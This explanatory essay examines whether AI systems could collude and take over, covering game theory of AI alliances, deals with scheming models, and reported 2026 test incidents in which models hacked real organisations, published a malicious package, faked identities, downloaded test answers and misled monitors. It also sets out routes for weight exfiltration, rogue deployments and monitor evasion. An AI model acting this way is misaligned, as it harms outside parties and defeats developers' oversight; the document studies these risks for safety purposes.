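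When Drexler posted the argument online in 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that it takes some hubris to expect twenty systems, all much smarter than you, to betray each other when they would all do better by cooperating, and that they might find a strategy the designer had missed. Drexler answered that he claimed only that some arrangements would resist collusion, so describing one that fails doesn't refute him. Yudkowsky offered no proof and accepted that weaker systems might well fail to cooperate. But he asked how people could use weak systems to stop stronger ones that someone else would build a few months later. Drexler answered that weak systems could help people design and test defences in advance, so that stronger systems could achieve little.

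Yudkowsky also disliked the idea of AI systems spying on each other. A system that has to catch others lying must be good at thinking about minds and deception, and he would rather not build those skills into an AI that nobody can trust.

Drexler is right that nobody has shown collusion to be inevitable, but developers may not meet his conditions. OpenAI's July test met hardly any of them. It involved many agents, but most were copies that exchanged messages freely, and the attack didn't need all of them. The test was not a trial of Drexler's proposal, because OpenAI had not set the agents up to check each other, but it suggests that his conditions won't arise by themselves.

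### Rival powers and the tribe between them

The online essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AI systems with conflicting aims would still join forces. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Colonial powers that had long fought each other still cooperated to enslave native peoples, which the essay attributes to communication. Suppose a member of a tribe offers to help one of two rival powers against the other. Before the next meeting with the tribe, the two powers talk to each other many times. The offer becomes a bargaining chip in their other negotiations, and the rival learns of it and makes a better one. The tribe loses because it rarely takes part in these negotiations, even though neither power is loyal to the other. People would be in the same position if AI systems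 could negotiate much faster with each other than with us.

A commenter on the essay objected that some AI systems might be only partly misaligned. These systems could form a coalition around the human interests they share, leaving the other systems in an alliance of convenience like the Axis in the Second World War.

In some colonial conquests, however, the weaker party had something the invader needed. Hernán Cortés, for example, defeated the Aztecs with the help of thousands of local allies, though those allies still came under Spanish rule.

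Frequent contact makes a bargain easier to strike but doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep it. A colonial power that cheated its rival might have to face the rival's army the next year. After a takeover, AI systems might have no such way to punish each other.

### Why a takeover makes promises hard to keep

Game theorists study this kind of trust with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. For two allied AI systems, cooperating would mean keeping their bargain and defecting would mean breaking it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, use the traditional payoffs:

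| Your choice | The other keeps the bargain | The other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the bargain | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Break it | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round, each player does better by breaking the bargain, whatever the other does. So both break it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping it.

Repetition can change this. Suppose both players use grim trigger, which *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) defines as cooperating until the opponent defects and then defecting permanently. Let d be the weight that a player gives to the next round compared with the current one. It is lower if the player is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Keeping the bargain earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. Breaking it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1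 − d). Keeping it is at least as good when:

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Cooperation can therefore last if each round counts at least half as much as the one before (d ≥ 0.5). When d is 0.9, keeping the bargain is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 14. When d is 0.2, breaking it is worth more, at 5.25 compared with 3.75.

This cooperation works only because a betrayed player can punish the other later. Suppose that, at the moment of victory, one ally can disable the other for good and collect 5 in every round from then on. That is worth 5/(1 − d), which is more than the 3/(1 − d) from continued cooperation, however much the ally cares about the future. Each ally can foresee this, so each has a reason to strike first or not to join at all. Revolutionary movements have often split in this way after winning.

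AI systems with different aims might keep from betraying one another after a takeover by making sure that each keeps enough power to hurt the others. They would have to arrange this in advance, probably without people noticing.

AI systems with different aims may not need much trust to form an alliance. The risk of betrayal makes an alliance less attractive, but it can still be better than the alternative. Suppose two AI systems expect people to switch them both off. If they take over together and then fight, each might have an even chance of ending up with everything. Both would prefer that to being switched off, unless their aims were so opposed that each would rather be switched off than risk the other winning.

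### Reading each other's code

Programs can sometimes inspect each other's decision-making before they agree to anything, which people can't do. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which two players each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. In a program equilibrium, neither player can do better by submitting a different program.

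The simplest example is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, both cooperate, even in a single round. A player who switches to a program that defects gains nothing, because the other program detects the difference and defects too. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this arrangement is very fragile. If someone adds an irrelevant comment to one copy's code, the two programs no longer match and cooperation fails.

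*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove mathematically that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each is looking for a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove of a statement that "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

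If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and so would cooperate itself, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, and both FairBots cooperate. This works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

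FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their PrudentBot also checks that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBots cooperate with each other and with FairBots, but exploit any program that cooperates unconditionally. If AI systems worked like this, they could be reliable allies to each other and still take advantage of people who trusted them.

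Today's neural networks can't use this method on each other, because their behaviour depends on billions of weights that nobody can yet read well enough to prove what a model will do. Ordinary code is much easier to analyse. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. With comments and revealing names removed from the code, the best model was right 88% of the time, which is impressive but falls short of proof.

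AI agents could still entrust part of a bargain to a simple program, such as one that releases one side's file only when the other side has delivered its own. But an agent could cheat on any part of the bargain that the program didn't control. The digital signatures that the July agents adopted gave even less assurance, because a signature helps to show who made a promise but not whether they will keep it. An AI system with a copy of another's weights could also test how the other behaves, but it would have the same problem as developers, whose models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

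### Expecting the other to choose as you do

Two players who think alike may be able to cooperate without any proof. If you are certain that the other player will make the same choice as you, either you both cooperate and get 3 or you both defect and get 1, so you should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality". Philosophers disagree about whether it is sound. Evidential decision theory accepts it because your choice is evidence about the other player's, while causal decision theory rejects it because your choice doesn't affect theirs.

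The two players don't have to be identical. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability b, and the opposite choice otherwise. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 3b on average and defecting is worth b + 5(1 − b). Cooperating is better if b is more than 5/7, or about 71%.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models respond to similarity in this way. They had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Eight almost always defected when nobody mentioned similarity. When given a score, six went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at high scores, making the full switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of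 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly discussed their own payoff and rarely mentioned the other player's welfare. They seem to have cooperated because they expected to gain, not out of loyalty. Similarity mattered more here than in the matching games described earlier, where copies already tended to agree.

Some of today's models can therefore use this kind of reasoning, but an alliance could not rely on it. The researchers gave the models the similarity score, which systems in a real alliance would have to estimate themselves. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, so another system might be able to fool them by pretending to be similar. Kundu and colleagues also found that cooperation became much harder with more than two players. A system with an independent 95% chance of matching each of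 19 others has only a 38% chance of matching them all.

The "common-sense" essay expects these difficulties to disappear in superintelligent systems. It argues that because some ways of reasoning are better than others, the best reasoners will end up thinking alike whatever their aims. They could then predict each other well enough to conspire without communicating, and people would be left out because they think differently. This is speculation about systems far beyond today's. The models that Kundu and colleagues tested responded very differently to the same scores. However, Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more, so models may become more alike in this respect.

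### Merging aims

The computer engineer Wei Dai has suggested that AI systems could avoid betrayal by merging their aims. Suppose one system aims to make paperclips and another aims to make postage stamps. They could build a successor that values both in agreed proportions and give it all their resources. Neither would then have to rely on the other's promises, because the successor would itself aim to make both.

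To build a shared successor, the two systems would need an exact description of what each wants. They would also have to verify that the successor had the agreed aims, and hand over power without giving either system a chance to cheat. Today's neural networks don't contain an explicit list of goals that anyone could copy into a successor, so this method is out of reach for now. The essay assumes that superintelligent systems will be able to specify their own values. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is more doubtful about less advanced systems. If a developer has failed to give an AI the intended aims, it is unclear why that AI would do better with its own successor, especially if it had to work in secret.

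### Informing on the group

A secret alliance also fails if one member tells people about it. Suppose that 700 agents share a secret, as many as joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that each independently has a 0.1% chance of informing. The chance that none of them does is 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. If each has a 1% chance of informing, that chance falls below 0.1%.

Copies of a model don't decide independently, however, which can make a secret much safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that training produced a model that never informs, and a 10% chance that it produced one whose copies each inform 1% of the time. On average, each agent still has a 0.1% chance of informing, but the secret now holds about 90% of the time. Adding more copies would barely change that, but adding a different model might.

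The silence of the July agents, none of which METR found trying to alert a person, doesn't show how other developers' models would behave.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) found large differences between models. The researchers put three copies of a model in a team with a fourth member that posted scripted messages. Each copy had a coding task it could not complete honestly, because one test contradicted the instructions. In a third of the teams, the fourth member announced that it had cheated by writing the expected answer into its code. The researchers then checked whether the copies mentioned this in their final reports to the user.

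Claude Opus 5.5 reported the cheating in at least 90% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87%. The other five models reported it in 0% to 20% of cases. Telling agents that a human auditor would review the team's chat made no reliable difference.

The GPT-5.6 Sol agents never opened the message, so they had nothing to report, and their silence wasn't an attempt to protect a peer. Informing was also unusually easy, since the agents had to write a report anyway and the peer they exposed was a stranger. The Claude agents hadn't cheated, unlike most agents running the other models, so they could inform without incriminating themselves. In a real conspiracy, informers might have to admit their own part. These rates therefore can't be used to predict how long a real secret would last, but they suggest that a developer's choice of monitor matters a great deal.

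What an agent says can also influence its peers. In the same experiment, 78% of DeepSeek agents cheated when the fourth member stayed silent. The share fell to 45% when the fourth member explained that it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, and rose to 98% when the fourth member admitted to cheating.

Monitoring can fail if the monitors come from the same population as the systems they watch. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a population in which aligned systems leave some resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything but lose part of it if a monitor catches them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that aligned systems give up 20% of their resources and misaligned ones lose half of theirs when caught. If nearly all the monitors are aligned and they catch 80% of offenders, misaligned systems lose 40% on average and die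 out. If half the monitors are misaligned, the monitors catch only 40% of offenders, and the average loss falls to 20%, the same as aligned systems give up. If the misaligned share of monitors rises further, misaligned systems lose less than aligned ones give up, so they spread.

### Why an AI might side with people

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes how AI could take over. In a discussion of that response, one commenter asked why misaligned AI systems would make deals only with each other, when one group of them could side with people and inform on the rest. People can make offers openly and back them with the law, whereas AI systems plotting a takeover would be lying and breaking the law, which makes their promises less believable.

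Another commenter supported making such offers but did not think they would reliably prevent a takeover. They thought AI systems would probably find some way to communicate, and that people seemed unlikely to offer them much of the world's future resources. At some point, people might be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth about the others. The first commenter replied that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy its weights to an outside computer. But they accepted that superintelligent systems would eventually become good at making deals, while people might not.

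A simple comparison shows what an offer has to achieve. Suppose an AI cares only about how much of the future's resources it can expect to control. Let q be the chance that a takeover succeeds and s the share that the AI would get, allowing for betrayal by its allies. Let w be the share that people offer and c the AI's confidence that they will pay. It joins the takeover if:

q × s > c × w

If the takeover has a 30% chance of success and would give the AI a 10% share, joining is worth 3%. If people offer a 5% share, the AI does better by siding with them only when its confidence in them is above 60%. At 50% confidence, their offer is worth 2.5%, so the AI joins the takeover. At 70%, the offer is worth 3.5%, so the AI sides with people.

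An offer can also make the takeover less attractive. If people make it to every member of the alliance, each has to consider that another may accept and inform on the others. If this lowers the chance of success from 30% to 20%, joining is worth only 2%, and the AI should accept the offer even at 50% confidence. Competition authorities use the same method against price-fixing cartels when they promise leniency to the first company that confesses.

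Some AI systems might be much easier to persuade. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that the case for deals is extremely strong if the AI values each extra share of resources less than the last. Suppose an AI values the 5% share it is offered at 90% of the 10% share it would get from a successful takeover. If it is 50% confident in the offer, the offer is worth 45% of a successful takeover, while joining the attempt is worth only 30%.

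### Whether people can make a credible offer

No company can give away 5% of the future, so recent proposals are more modest. Redwood Research suggests deals with "early schemers", AI systems that hide misaligned aims and plan strategically but are too weak to take over. Such a system should expect its developer to replace it soon, probably with models that don't share its aims. It can negotiate with people but not with those future models, which don't exist yet. In return for payment, it might demonstrate that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, or reveal the signals it uses to collude with other systems.

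Because an AI can't own property or sign contracts, the developer would pay a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The trustees would usually hold most of the money in reserve until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

Redwood Research sees the difficulty of making credible commitments as the main obstacle. It borrows this idea from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states fight wars when a settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers was that the two sides may be unable to guarantee that they will keep to the settlement.

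AI systems have good reason to doubt an offer from their developer. Developers often test models in fictional situations, and they can train false beliefs into a model using invented documents. An offer to reward a confession could easily be another test. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, current models have no source of information that is secure against this kind of manipulation. A more capable AI might be able to judge how hard it would be to fake the evidence for an offer, especially if it worked on AI research.

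One possible remedy is for developers to adopt formal honesty policies. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposal by Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton, in which developers would mark genuine offers with a credible tag and compensate models they had deceived in safety tests. But many of those tests work only if the model believes the situation is real. If the model learned to look for the tag, it might treat everything without one as a test.

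Transformer reports that, in a small trial, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks instead of lying to the experimenters. In some versions, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers made the donation. The trial suggests that giving a model another option can change its behaviour, but the money had no more effect than a chance to raise its objections with Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

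Even an AI that believes an offer is genuine may doubt that it will benefit. The taxonomy points out that people could later confiscate the money, and that those making the offer may have no authority over future governments. People would also have doubts, because they can't immediately check an AI's promise not to take over. The taxonomy therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and verify quickly, such as an immediate payment for evidence of misalignment.

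Such payments could backfire. As Transformer notes, a model that can sell evidence of its own scheming has a reason to scheme and keep the evidence. Payments could also give a misaligned AI the resources it needs for a takeover. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes letting AI systems hold assets through corporations, argues in response to this worry that misaligned systems would try to acquire resources anyway, and that the law could at least monitor these corporations and seize their assets.

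Some misaligned systems might have aims that a developer could easily satisfy. Most of the July agents were apparently only trying to pass a test, so OpenAI could have promised a pass to any agent that correctly reported an impossible task or revealed the message board. The agents would still have had to believe the promise, and some might have falsely claimed that their tasks were impossible. But OpenAI controlled the scores, so it could have granted the pass immediately, without a foundation or a promise about the distant future.

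## What breaking out of a company would take

AI systems that trusted each other completely would still be running on computers that their developer owns and can switch off. To keep running against the developer's wishes, they would have to break out of its control, which can mean three things. Agents can attack outside systems while still running on the developer's computers. A model's weights can end up on hardware that the developer doesn't control, where the model can run. Or agents can form a rogue deployment on the developer's own computers.

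In 2026, models from at least four developers attacked outside systems during tests. None of those attacks involved stolen weights or a rogue deployment.

### What each kind needs

| | Attacking from inside | Running copied weights elsewhere | Rogue deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A route to the internet | The weights, and a way to send out a very large file | The ability to start agents on the company's machines |
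| Computing power | The company supplies it | Rented or hacked machines with specialised chips | The company's, used without its knowledge |
| Money | Little or none | Rent for as long as the copy runs, unless the machines are hacked | None |
| Persistence | Lasts only as long as the run | New machines whenever a host shuts off the old ones | A way to restart after staff stop some of the agents |
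| Concealment | From the company's monitoring, for hours or days | From hosting companies and investigators | From the company itself, indefinitely |
| What ends it | The company stops the run | Someone finds and shuts down every copy | The company finds the agents and removes them |
| How far systems have got | Several real break-ins | Parts of the job, in tests | Small ones plausible, according to METR |

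Attacking from inside the company is easiest because the company supplies everything an agent needs except a way out. Such an attack is also the easiest to stop, although any passwords or programs the agent leaves on outside machines can remain after the attack ends.

### One faulty test setup, four companies

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs for such cases after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack. In all three cases, the model was taking a hacking test built by an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available.

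Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious.

Other companies' models also got out through Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of its fictional target. Meta disclosed a similar mix-up a day later. Its model broke into a real company with the same name as the invented one it was supposed to hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The journalist Jyoti Mann adds in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model changed the company's internal systems. Google had three cases in May but disclosed them only when the Wall Street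 Journal asked, according to press reports quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

There is no sign that agents worked together in any of the Irregular cases. Anthropic's cases each involved a single agent, which worked for 10 to 34 hours per run. But the models reacted very differently to evidence that they had left the test.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise anyway, because the names matched, and kept attacking in all four of its runs. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

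An unreleased Anthropic model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica of the whole internet. The model stopped when it noticed that a machine it had broken into belonged to an unrelated account. Stopping may have been luck, since the model usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the run from earlier points. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, found it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems.

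Google's model ended each of its three intrusions after working out that it had reached a real company. OpenAI's model seems to have mistaken the website for part of the simulation. It is unclear whether Meta's model did the same, or what ended its attack or OpenAI's.

### How Claude Mythos 5 explained away the evidence

Anthropic is most concerned about the case involving Claude Mythos 5. The model learned that an employee of its fictional target would install a software package that did not yet exist. It spent most of the run getting the account it needed to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but the model was preparing another when its time ran out.

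Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided the internet was simulated and never seriously reconsidered. When security scanners installed the package, it mistook them for scripted characters in the exercise.

To find out how sincere this was, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. In the original run, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the systems were real.

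Anthropic also replayed the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might be real but was about as likely to go ahead. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

A reminder to stay within the test stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. The model's recent activity seems to have influenced it more than the reminder did, which is a problem for any safeguard that depends on telling an agent the rules once at the start.

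It is therefore hard to say whether Mythos 5 knew that it had left the test. It could recognise the evidence, but its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After these experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had also been misaligned, because their reasoning was biased and they pursued their task recklessly.

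### Fake identities and borrowed accounts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

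These agents did not escape from a sandbox. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities, and used these to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

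The tests ended after an alert, when AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute shut down every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the test. AISI says the evidence is mixed on whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Some of these agents helped each other, unlike the agents in Anthropic's cases. One left public messages on GitHub inviting others with the same challenge to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. That agent was probably running Mythos 5, since AISI attributed all the other forbidden actions to that model.

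This cooperation was limited, but it involved models from two rival companies, which the Hugging Face attack did not. It also required no trust, because an agent can use a working password without knowing who left it or what they want.

### Faulty tests or persistent agents

Many security experts see these cases as failures of basic testing practice. Semafor quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who calls keeping models off the internet during tests a matter of "basic control measures". The Irregular cases span four companies, but because they all came from one firm's tests, they are much weaker evidence than separate breakouts from four well-built sandboxes would be. Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests.

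The case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also began with an open connection. According to The Next Web (2026), Kimi noticed that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the answers to its test and read them. It knew that it was reaching outside the sandbox, but it acted alone, and it hacked nobody because the answers were freely available. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) attributes the finding to Frontier Security, an American firm that was testing the model.

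Frontier Security had built its sandbox with AISI's software. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Frontier Security blames the model's lack of guardrails, while AISI blames the way the tester configured the sandbox.

They can both be right, because models that got out in the same way behaved differently afterwards. Google's model stopped when it recognised a real company, but Claude Opus 4.7 did not. The office of US congressman Greg Casar made a related objection in a letter to Anthropic, pointing out that the earliest case then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Mythos 5 had reached a correct conclusion and then reasoned its way out of it.

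Developers also can't expect to remove every gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a review of recent tests in the company's own sandboxes. The review found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, but it found several configuration mistakes that models had used without compromising anything outside.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 5,000 training and test environments, each with a 0.1% chance of containing an unnoticed gap. The company would have about five such gaps. If agents run thousands of times in each environment, they will probably find even a gap that only one agent in a thousand would find. Better configuration reduces the number of gaps, but more capable agents can use gaps that earlier ones would have missed. OpenAI's agents had already got out through an unknown flaw, without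 anyone leaving a connection open.

How often agents look for gaps also depends on their training. To study this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. Anthropic also thinks it made a mistake when it left out of Mythos 5's training some exercises that would have rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It left them out after staff found a version trained without them more pleasant to use.

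Training can make models less willing to cause harm. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models misbehaved only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate what they would do on the real internet. Still, it is far too high for a developer to rely on a model's restraint when a sandbox fails.

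Faulty tests caused most of these cases, and fixing the tests would have prevented them. But better tests may not prevent future cases, because the same models also work for customers, with more safeguards but without a sandbox to keep them off the internet.

### Copying the weights

Attacking someone else's website doesn't free a model from its developer. For that, its weights have to leave, and something has to run them.

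In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, an early set of tests for this. It divided the job into four parts: getting hold of the weights, obtaining money and computing power, setting up a copy, and keeping the copy running. The best models of the time could rent servers from cloud companies and copy out weights protected by simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Success on AISI's self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

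Those tests used simplified settings, and passing the parts separately is easier than doing the whole job while people try to stop it. A model with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. But a model that can try repeatedly without anyone noticing has a much better chance.

The Mythos 5 case shows some of the same obstacles outside the laboratory. The model tried to buy a phone number so that it could register an email address. It tried payment credentials it had found and searched for cryptocurrency, but failed to get any money. It then found a free email service that didn't require a number. A copy that had to rent expensive machines every month could not have avoided paying so easily.

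Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, so that copying it out means sending a one-terabyte file. That would take nearly three hours at 100 megabytes per second and nearly twelve days at one megabyte per second, so a developer that restricts outgoing traffic gains time to notice. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and the company has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights.

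Running the copy would take at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $28,000 a month. A criminal group could afford this, and a model that was good at fraud might too. But that money would pay for only one installation, which could run a modest number of agents, and the hosting company could close the account at any time.

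### A hidden group inside

A rogue deployment avoids most of these difficulties. In the spring of 2026, METR used its access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine whether AI agents could start one. In this study, the Frontier Risk Report, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR found that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

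METR based this partly on the agents' strengths and weaknesses. They could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, which are the skills a hidden group would need most.

Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power. An agent might start extra copies of itself to get help with a task, but those copies would have little reason to keep hiding once the task was over.

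METR also tested monitoring by having one of its researchers spend several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Today's models need to write out their reasoning to do anything hard, so monitors would have the equivalent of those notes.

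Anthropic's later work on Mythos 5 weakens this reassurance somewhat. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model's excuses misled the monitor, though Mythos 5 apparently did not write them for that purpose. Other monitors did better, including a new one that blocks actions as they happen.

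METR expected robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and the events at OpenAI that July partly matched that expectation. Axios reports that agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and obtained credentials for several internal systems. This was much of the access a rogue deployment would need, though the agents made little effort to hide. Staff stopped the activity once they treated it as an emergency, which fits METR's judgement that such a group would not survive a determined response.

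### Why staying could be more dangerous than leaving

An escaped copy without large computing resources may matter less than a hidden group that has them, even though nobody can simply switch the escaped copy off. If a company has 100,000 chips and a rogue deployment secretly uses 1% of them, that deployment has 1,000 chips, almost 80 times as many as the escaped copy with 13, and it pays no rent. Its activity is also easier to disguise, because thousands of legitimate agents are doing similar work on the same machines.

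The escaped copy would also fall behind as its developer trained better models, because it would be stuck with the weights it left with unless it could afford to train new ones. A group of AIs that stayed hidden inside the company could bring in each new model, as in the takeover scenario that Ajeya Cotra describes.

The danger from an escaped model depends heavily on the resources it can get, as openly released models show. Moonshot has made Kimi K3's weights available for anyone to download, so people can already run copies that Moonshot can't switch off. An escaped copy of a similar model would therefore add little to the existing danger. The danger would increase much more if the escaped model were far more capable than any public one, especially if it could hack well enough to take over other people's machines instead of renting its own.

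A group hidden inside the company keeps its advantages only until it is discovered. If staff find it, they can cut off its computing power all at once, whereas finding one escaped copy doesn't reveal where the others are. A misaligned system might therefore do best to use the company's resources while it can and keep a copy of its weights elsewhere in case it is caught. It would have to steal the weights without triggering an alarm that exposed the group.

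## From coordinated agents to catastrophe

AI systems that hid inside a company or ran on stolen machines would still have to turn that position into lasting power over people. Nothing like this has happened, so arguments that it could happen rely on arithmetic and scenarios. The AI systems win in some scenarios because there are so many of them, and in others because people have come to depend on them.

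### Winning by numbers

Early accounts of AI takeover usually involved superintelligence, an AI so far beyond people that it could invent decisive weapons or talk anyone into anything. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky tried to explain how a takeover could happen without it. He assumed that AI systems would be only about as capable as people and would coordinate against us, then estimated how many there might be.

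His calculation depends on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He assumed that it would take 10³⁰ operations (simple sums) to train the first AI that could do any job a person can do remotely, and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run one copy. If the company then used the same amount of computation to run copies, it would get:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

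That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, equal in number to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more machines.

The division is correct, but 300 million copies could run at once only if training had taken a year. If the same hardware had finished training in four months, it could run about 950 million. The result also depends heavily on the two inputs, which Karnofsky adapted from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra. With a tenth of the training computation and ten times as much computation to run each copy, there would be 3 million copies. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central estimates would give a higher figure than his, because they assume that training takes much more computation.

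Some of his assumptions are out of date. He imagined one system arriving around 2036 after an enormous training run, which would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices. Agents that can do days of skilled software work arrived about ten years earlier, after much smaller runs. Companies also can't free up all their training hardware afterwards, because they need it to serve customers and train the next model. Counting operations is no longer enough either, since an agent working on a long task also takes up a lot of memory.

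More recent estimates are lower but still large. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a rough calculation from October 2025, suggests that a company like OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", counting only tasks that AI could already do. The estimate ranges from 400,000 to about 300 million. A year later, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated from memory supplies that the AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once, using leading models. A company with a tenth of that memory could run between 3 million and 17 million.

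Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the top AI developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, but that their share may become much larger within a few years.

A leading company can therefore probably run millions of agents, thousands of times as many as used the message board in July. But the group would be that large only if every agent joined.

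### A place that nobody can switch off

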